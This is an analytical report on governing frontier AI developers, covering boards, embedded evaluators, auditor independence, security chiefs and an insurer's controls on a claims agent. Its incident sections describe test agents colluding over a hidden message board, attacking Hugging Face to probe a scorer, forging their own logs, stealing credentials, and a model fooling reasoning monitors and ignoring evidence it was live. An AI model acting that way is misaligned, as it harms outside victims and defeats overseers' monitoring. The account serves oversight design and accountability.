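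The internal team's role is less clear. The board committee is to hear from "the internal and external auditors", which suggests that the signatories see the team as auditors. But the team must also make sure that somebody fixes the problems it finds, and a team that manages repairs will sooner or later have to audit its own work. Companies could solve this by leaving repairs to the engineers and having the team verify them. They also need to decide who can dismiss the head of the team. The Accord doesn't stop a chief executive from doing so, but Schuett's case for internal audit depends on auditors who don't need the chief executive's approval.

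The outside auditor's task is even less defined. The Accord names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what they must test, according to *Trump's AI Accord* in The National Law Review. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

The December meeting added dates, but some of its commitments were firmer than others. Members of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met company representatives, and CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement that followed. According to the statement, the signatories "committed" to minimum standards for internal controls and agreed to form the team and hire the auditor. The weakest promise concerns the board committee, the only one of the four layers with any authority over a chief executive. Each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance.

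The technical controls meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems have no completion date. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length and shows that the companies need only announce "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls by 31 December. The order is also odd, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards have to exist. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be checking the company against rules she helped draft.

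### What boards can do

Directors of US companies have a legal duty of oversight, so they can't leave safety entirely to management. Their power over a particular model varies widely between developers.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest explicit power. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. Outside directors have extensive authority on paper, but they work part-time and depend largely on executives to tell them when a release may need to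 be halted.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and when Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it planned for them to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The Trust must approve some Risk Reports but doesn't otherwise review models. An important limit on its strength is that the 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent.

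Meta's board is much less independent of its chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. He can therefore replace any director who opposes him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, now part of SpaceX. Either company can set up the board committee that the Accord describes and fill it with people with no management duties, but they would keep their seats only as long as the founder wanted.

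A controlling founder isn't necessarily careless. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade developers on safety, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Anthropic came first overall and led on governance. The grades cover much more than board structure, so they can't show the effect of founder control alone. But at Meta and xAI, how careful the company is depends heavily on its founder, and the board can do little if he changes his mind.

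### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board found in November 2023 that its legal powers were of little use without support. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors used their legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

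Over the weekend the directors gave staff and investors no detailed explanation. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it. Many employees had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale. By late Tuesday Altman had an agreement to return, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board.

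The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, that it had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

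The directors may have been wrong about Altman, or they may have been right and explained themselves badly. In either case, they had the legal authority to dismiss him but not the effective power to do so, because the company could not have operated without the people who took his side. The committee's later power to halt a release may prove easier to use, because staff who would resign to save a popular chief executive probably wouldn't resign over a three-week delay to a model.

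### Evaluators inside the company

A board needs some information from sources other than management, but for years developers also controlled most of what outside testers could see and publish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. Developers also decide what goes in the long reports they publish themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted of his company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

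On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's Altman called this a good idea and said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

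Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The two companies' terms differ considerably. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings. OpenAI linked these assessments to its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

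| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the systems access of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data or privileged legal material, and usually no model architecture | Selected models, code, data and staff, as each agreed project requires |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Terms vary; Apollo will publish two reports subject to redactions, while Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
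| Independence | METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic selected it | OpenAI selected all four, and in many cases approves individual team members |

Anthropic's terms came after a dispute. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, described Anthropic as having become more open in the talks. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

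Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR seems to qualify, but it is harder to see how Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would. Anthropic wants Faculty to evaluate its models, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing safeguards together. Even if Faculty's evaluators are scrupulous, Accenture would have a great deal to lose if they angered Anthropic.

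OpenAI's arrangements are limited in length and scope. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, investigating whether models have secretly worked against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

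Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge, since none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar complaint. They had reason to resent the company, but the published terms support them on this point. Apollo also cannot publish what it hears in conversation, such as an engineer's claim that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but that gives readers only a hint.

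Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement. The article also reports that evaluators had little time to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

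Anthropic has already limited what METR could publish about it. In November, in a project separate from the embedded team, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger. METR disclosed that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Both accounts can be true, but the public has to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

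Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't end their contract. Even they don't always get results. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. METR's six people can publish a warning, but they depend on a director, a customer or an official to act on it.

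### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the state of Gujarat, which required certain plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For two years the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy.

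Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

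The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the money or the repeat measurements. Some of the design would also be difficult to copy for AI. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions and check them against a legal limit, but two competent evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether the same model would sabotage its developer. Gujarat also had enough auditors for a lottery, whereas a lottery among a handful of AI evaluators would keep picking the same ones. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The finding about incentives should carry over better, because AI evaluators may be more idealistic than pollution auditors but still depend on the client for their next contract.

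Anthropic has proposed something similar to the Gujarat design. According to The Decoder, the federal framework it recommends would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a system of ratings and assignment to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. In November, Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic still picks its own evaluators, as does OpenAI.

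Companies could give their AI auditors some independence without a new law. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law has required a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to hire the financial auditor. A public board also inspects the audit firms. A committee of an AI developer's board could appoint the AI auditor, fix the fee for several years and disclose any early dismissal. This would protect the auditor from the chief executive, although it would offer less protection at Meta, where the chief executive effectively chooses the committee.

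Illinois legislators put audit provisions into SB 315, and two California bills from 2025 approached auditing in different ways. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about their conduct.

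SB 813's offer of legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them, the problem Duflo and her colleagues found in Gujarat. The scheme would then depend on how readily the attorney general withdrew licences. AB 1405 would not create demand for audits, but it would let the public identify auditors and report bad ones. A state could sensibly do both. California's existing law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment but not to hire an auditor.

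### Auditing without a standard

Sceptics ask what standard an AI auditor should measure a company against. An accountant has accounting standards and a pollution inspector has a legal limit, whereas the Accord leaves its standards for later. In its review of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that audits and several other requirements depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. If each auditor invents her own test, a customer can learn from a clean report only that the company passed some test.

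This objection has some historical support. Britain made company audits compulsory in 1900, decades before accountants had formal standards for what the accounts should contain. In 1931 prosecutors tried Harold Morland, the auditor of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, for approving accounts that used hidden reserves to make a loss-making business look profitable. Witnesses testified that other respectable companies did the same, and the jury acquitted him. But Britain would have been foolish to ban audits until the standards were ready, because cases like this one showed what the standards needed to cover.

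An auditor can also start with the company's own rules. Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This doesn't require agreement on what level of safety is enough. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could check the past month's security alerts to see how often staff followed the 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity.

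The obvious weakness is that the company writes the rules. A developer that promises little will pass easily, and one that is about to fail can revise its policy first. Anthropic revised its policy three times between February and July 2026, for its own reasons. An auditor can limit the damage by publishing each change with her findings and reporting any rule too vague to check, but she can't strengthen a weak rule.

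In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Twice the earlier rate is the pace named in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy together and thought the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

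METR, an outside group, had tested Anthropic against the company's own written rule, on a question that could trigger its conditional commitments to delay. The result fell almost exactly on the threshold, with an uncertainty range extending well to either side. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its position. Under the company's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the rule in such cases, and METR can publish its disagreement but cannot appeal.

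## Security chiefs inside AI developers

Outside evaluators like METR can warn a developer, but they can't shut down its models. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers at night, only the developer's own staff can stop it, and the people on call may well work for the security chief.

A security chief's most familiar job is to protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a stolen copy can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor or recall it, and can often retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

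A security chief also has to protect the company from its own staff. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. They said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. Insiders can also do harm without taking anything. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Some employees can also use unreleased models without the safeguards that apply to customers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* therefore lists preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" as one of the company's goals.

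Security chiefs' newest job is to protect outsiders from the developer's own models while staff train, test or work with them. Ordinary corporate security mostly assumes that an attacker starts outside and wants something the company has, but in a hacking test the developer removes its own model's safeguards and tells it to break into something. Alarms are less useful in these tests because almost everything in the logs looks like an attack. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for several developers, estimates in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models attacked real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

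An AI developer has less financial reason to stop its models from breaking into strangers' systems than to protect its own customers' data. A company that leaks its customers' data will probably lose customers. If its model breaks into a stranger's system, the losses fall on other people, and the company may lose nothing unless someone traces the attack.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

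*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer. Sella Nevo and colleagues also proposed five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
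| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Good standard practice is enough for the lower levels. At level 3, a company has to keep the weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access, and assume that one of them might be a thief. The highest levels require isolated networks, special hardware that lets people use a model without copying it, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Limiting the speed helps because weights are large. If a model takes up a terabyte and the only connection out carries a megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days,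 during which somebody might notice. RAND's researchers thought that level 5 would take years of further investment and probably government help.

These levels are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them by giving 100 professionals $10 million and a year to attempt a theft. They still show why a security chief argues with researchers. Most of the measures slow research down, and their benefit is hard to see because it consists of preventing a theft.

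The scale measures protection against theft, so a developer could reach level 5 and still let its models attack outsiders. Some safeguards reduce both risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes blocking all outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, which hinders thieves and misbehaving models.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI ran the test, ExploitGym, on its own infrastructure. Outside developers created ExploitGym and say that some of its tasks may be impossible. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

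Many of the agents (copies of a model working on a task with tools) that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had set up a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't make the check that worried them, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

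OpenAI chose the test, turned off the safeguards and launched the agents, so it was responsible for containing them. This holds even though the people who wrote the impossible tasks, or the supplier of the software in which the agents found flaws, could also be blamed.

OpenAI was also responsible for watching the agents. It already had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible but a little flattering, since OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring methods. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found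 small forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked, so a security team can't rely on a single log.

The staff had several chances to act before then. The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
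| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
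| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in the research systems | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up in the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

The decision on 27 June looks the worst in hindsight, because the test continued even though responders had connected the suspicious activity to it and had seen the message board. The staff only "advised", which suggests that someone else would have made the decision. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage had the authority to act but did not know about the message board that their own responders had identified. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described this as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

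OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, as a good corporate security team does after a supplier announces a breach. It did not yet suspect its own models. Hugging Face had by then contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 19 July, between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders then ended the tests as part of ordinary incident response and reported to executives throughout. OpenAI describes no dispute over their authority to do this. The authority to act had been less clear when the evidence was weaker, and OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights"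 for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying victims and approving a restart.

Stopping all work with this family of models was difficult even though the whole company supported the effort. Staff had reported by 23 July that the work had ended, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had missed.

OpenAI is the only source for this account of who knew what. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to study the agents' behavior, and the company's response was outside their scope. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some of their judgments in drafting.

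### One firm's model in another firm's test

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models had broken into real organisations while working in test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and neither company had noticed.

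In one test, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database of its users. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security firm. The third model, which was internal, broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the company as real. None of the victims Anthropic could contact had detected anything.

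The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case, which Meta disclosed in August. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also among Irregular's affected customers, in a matter separate from Hugging Face. Irregular says the later disclosures all trace back to the issue Anthropic had already reported, and that it arose from a single test scenario. If so, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all failed to catch the same faulty scenario.

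Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. In a post, the company says that it checks invented names but missed this little-known website, that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that it needs a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup. It also says that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Zack Korman, who runs a security company, told The Record that the post was "full of excuses". Irregular had also written that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. A professor interviewed for the same article thought this was probably true but potentially misleading, since the victims were not customers.

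It is unclear who is responsible for a test when one firm designs the environment and another supplies the model. Irregular built the scenario and left the connection open. Anthropic wrote the instructions, removed the safeguards and could have checked the connection itself. In keeping with a blameless review, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude to repairs, but it does not settle who pays the victims. It is also open to Thompson's complaint about inquiries that avoid individual blame.

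Responsibility depends partly on what went wrong. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation after a more thorough assessment, which found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The contractor is partly at fault for an open connection, but the developer is responsible for a model that ignores such evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had trouble with Mythos 5 in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access, so better configuration alone would not have prevented that problem.

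The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, which shows that preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

On balance, the developer should answer to the public for any test of its unreleased models, wherever the test takes place, because it knows the most about them and decided to remove their safeguards. The contractor should answer to the developer for providing the environment they agreed on. Their contract can divide the cost, and EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organisations that buy AI models to ask how the cost is divided. But a contract can't ensure that a network connection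 is closed, so someone at the developer should have to test the connection before each run and sign for the result.

Some politicians want the government to set the rules. In an August letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

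### Pauses and reassigned engineers

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack on 25 July, along with models derived from it. During its wider two-week pause in August, it moved staff to security and safety work. Its reasoning monitors must now run on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This closes the gap that mattered in July, but such monitors can be fooled. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on its past incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the events as not real. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen did catch it.

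Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its search turned up the first suspicious records. It resumed internal tests fairly quickly but kept those run by outside partners suspended for longer. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep the test environment off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what it may attack, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. Most of these precautions take little effort, and several would probably have prevented the July incidents, which makes their absence harder to excuse.

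Anthropic's largest transfer of staff came before the incidents. In early April its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

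This is the best public example of a developer's security staff overriding commercial plans without a disaster to cite. Yet Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The engineers were defending what the company obviously owned, such as weights and customer data. A contractor's test environment contained nothing worth stealing, so it must have looked like a low priority.

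### The power to stop a run

A security chief needs the power to stop a training run or a test before anyone has proved what is wrong. The responders on 27 June may have had enough authority, but they had no rule for when to use it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The company is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once and end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. A chief also can't use her authority over a model unless her staff know where all its copies are running.

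The security chief should report to someone outside research. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the presidential commission that investigated recommended that NASA's safety office report directly to the head of the agency. When NASA lost Columbia in 2003, investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. They recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule. Monitoring at an AI developer depends on computing power much as NASA's safety staff depended on money. It needs a lot, so a head of research who controls the supply could deprive the monitors of it without ever overruling the security chief.

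A security chief needs to be able to speak to the board without the chief executive's permission. In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stolen details of its technology. Executives told employees and the board but not the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denied. Regular private meetings between directors and the security chief would make such warnings less risky to give. They would also protect a chief who might otherwise feel pressure to keep quiet about a breach. Uber's former security chief was prosecuted for doing so.

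There are good reasons not to let a security chief veto a run with nobody able to overrule her. An officer whose main job is to prevent disasters might stop too much. She may also lack the knowledge to tell a dangerous model from a badly designed task, which often takes researchers who study model behaviour. And some of the riskiest work is safety testing. If OpenAI's security chief had banned hacking tests in June, Hugging Face would have been safer in July, but OpenAI would have known less about what its models could do.

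Having the final say doesn't improve a person's judgment, and a veto would not have helped on 27 June if the people holding it had agreed with the on-call staff. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

These objections are much stronger against a permanent veto than against a short stop. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. Stopping it for 12 hours would waste $1.8 million, and stopping it for two weeks about $50 million. Developers already accept losses on the smaller scale. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat.

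A sensible compromise would let the security chief, or whoever is on call for her, stop any run for a day or two without asking permission. The chief executive could then overrule her, but only in writing and after sending a copy of her objection to the board's safety committee. Restarting a run should be harder than stopping one. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after taking the compromised service offline, before the leaders in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

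## Executives and security chiefs in organisations that adopt AI

A company that buys access to a frontier model can choose which systems and data the model can access, and can disconnect the model, but it can't pause the model's training or repair its faults. The company's executives make those choices, usually with much less information than the developer has. Its security chief also has to keep out attackers who use AI, whether or not the company uses AI itself.

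A hypothetical Irish insurer wants an AI agent to handle home and motor claims. The agent would read each claim, compare it with the policy, ask the customer for missing documents and pay small claims without human approval.

### Inventory, owner and risk tier

The insurer should start with an inventory of every AI system it uses, because management can't restrict systems it doesn't know about. The list has to include tools that staff signed up for on their own and AI features that suppliers have added to older software. For example, a scanning tool that the head of claims bought in 2023 might now send customers' letters to an outside model. Each entry should record the supplier, the model, the data the system can read and the actions it can take.

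Every system on the list then needs an accountable owner. For the claims agent, this should be the head of claims, since her department gets the savings and will have to deal with the mistakes. Owning an agent properly takes time, so an executive who owns forty probably owns most of them in name only.

The organisation then assigns the system a risk tier, which determines how much checking it gets. A tool that drafts letters for a person to send might go in the lowest tier, one that changes customers' records in the middle, and one that pays money or refuses claims at the top. It is safer to set the tier by the worst thing the system could do with its access than by its intended purpose. A customer can divert an agent from that purpose by hiding instructions in an uploaded document, a trick called prompt injection.

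Several executives share responsibility for the agent. The head of claims, as its business owner, decides whether it is worth having and answers for what it does. The CISO controls how it connects to the company's systems and watches for abuse. A chief AI officer, a post that many governments have also created, keeps the inventory and sets common rules, but shouldn't own the agents, because that would mean judging their own projects. The general counsel works out which laws apply and negotiates the contract. The chief executive settles disputes among them and accepts risks too large for one department. The board sets limits on the company's overall risk and asks for evidence that managers keep to them, but it doesn't need to approve every chatbot.

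### What the insurer can't check

Before signing, the insurer can run the agent on 5,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It can plant hidden instructions in a few of the claims to see whether the agent follows them. It can also read the contract to find out whether the supplier may train on customers' data, where the supplier stores the data and how soon it must report a breach.

The insurer can't inspect the training data, find out how well the developer protects the model's weights, or establish whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It has to rely on the developer's system card and whatever outside evaluators have been able to publish, so even a diligent buyer takes a good deal on trust. If the insurer buys the agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model, it has to trust both companies, and the software firm may know little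 more about the model than the insurer does.

If the insurer trusts the supplier, it should at least set conditions. It can demand notice before the supplier changes the model, the right to stay on the old version for a few months, and time to repeat its test on the 5,000 claims. It should also settle in the contract who pays when the agent causes a loss.

A supplier can also disappear at short notice, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026. An insurer that had dismissed most of its claims staff would be in serious trouble unless it had already tested a second model or kept enough trained people to pay urgent claims by hand.

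### Permissions

Permissions limit the damage even when the model is wrong or someone has tricked it. The agent should have its own account, never an employee's login, so that the logs show which actions were the agent's. It should be able to open only the claims it is working on. The insurer might let it pay up to €500 per claim, only to a bank account that the customer registered before claiming, and no more than €250,000 a day in total. The payments system has to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore limits that are only written into its instructions.

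A spending cap doesn't protect a customer if the agent refuses her valid claim. She may not know the refusal was a mistake and may not complain, so the insurer should let the agent recommend a refusal but have a person decide. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

The insurer's responsibility chart includes a column for vetoes.

| Step | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed | Can refuse or stop |
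| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Chief AI officer's staff | Chief AI officer | Department heads, CISO | Board | CISO, who can block unlisted tools |
| Risk tier | Chief AI officer's staff | Chief AI officer | Head of claims, CISO, general counsel | Chief executive | General counsel, who can raise the tier |
| Supplier checks | Purchasing and security staff | Head of claims | General counsel, chief AI officer | Finance director | CISO, general counsel |
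| Permissions | Engineers | Head of claims | CISO, finance director | Claims staff | CISO |
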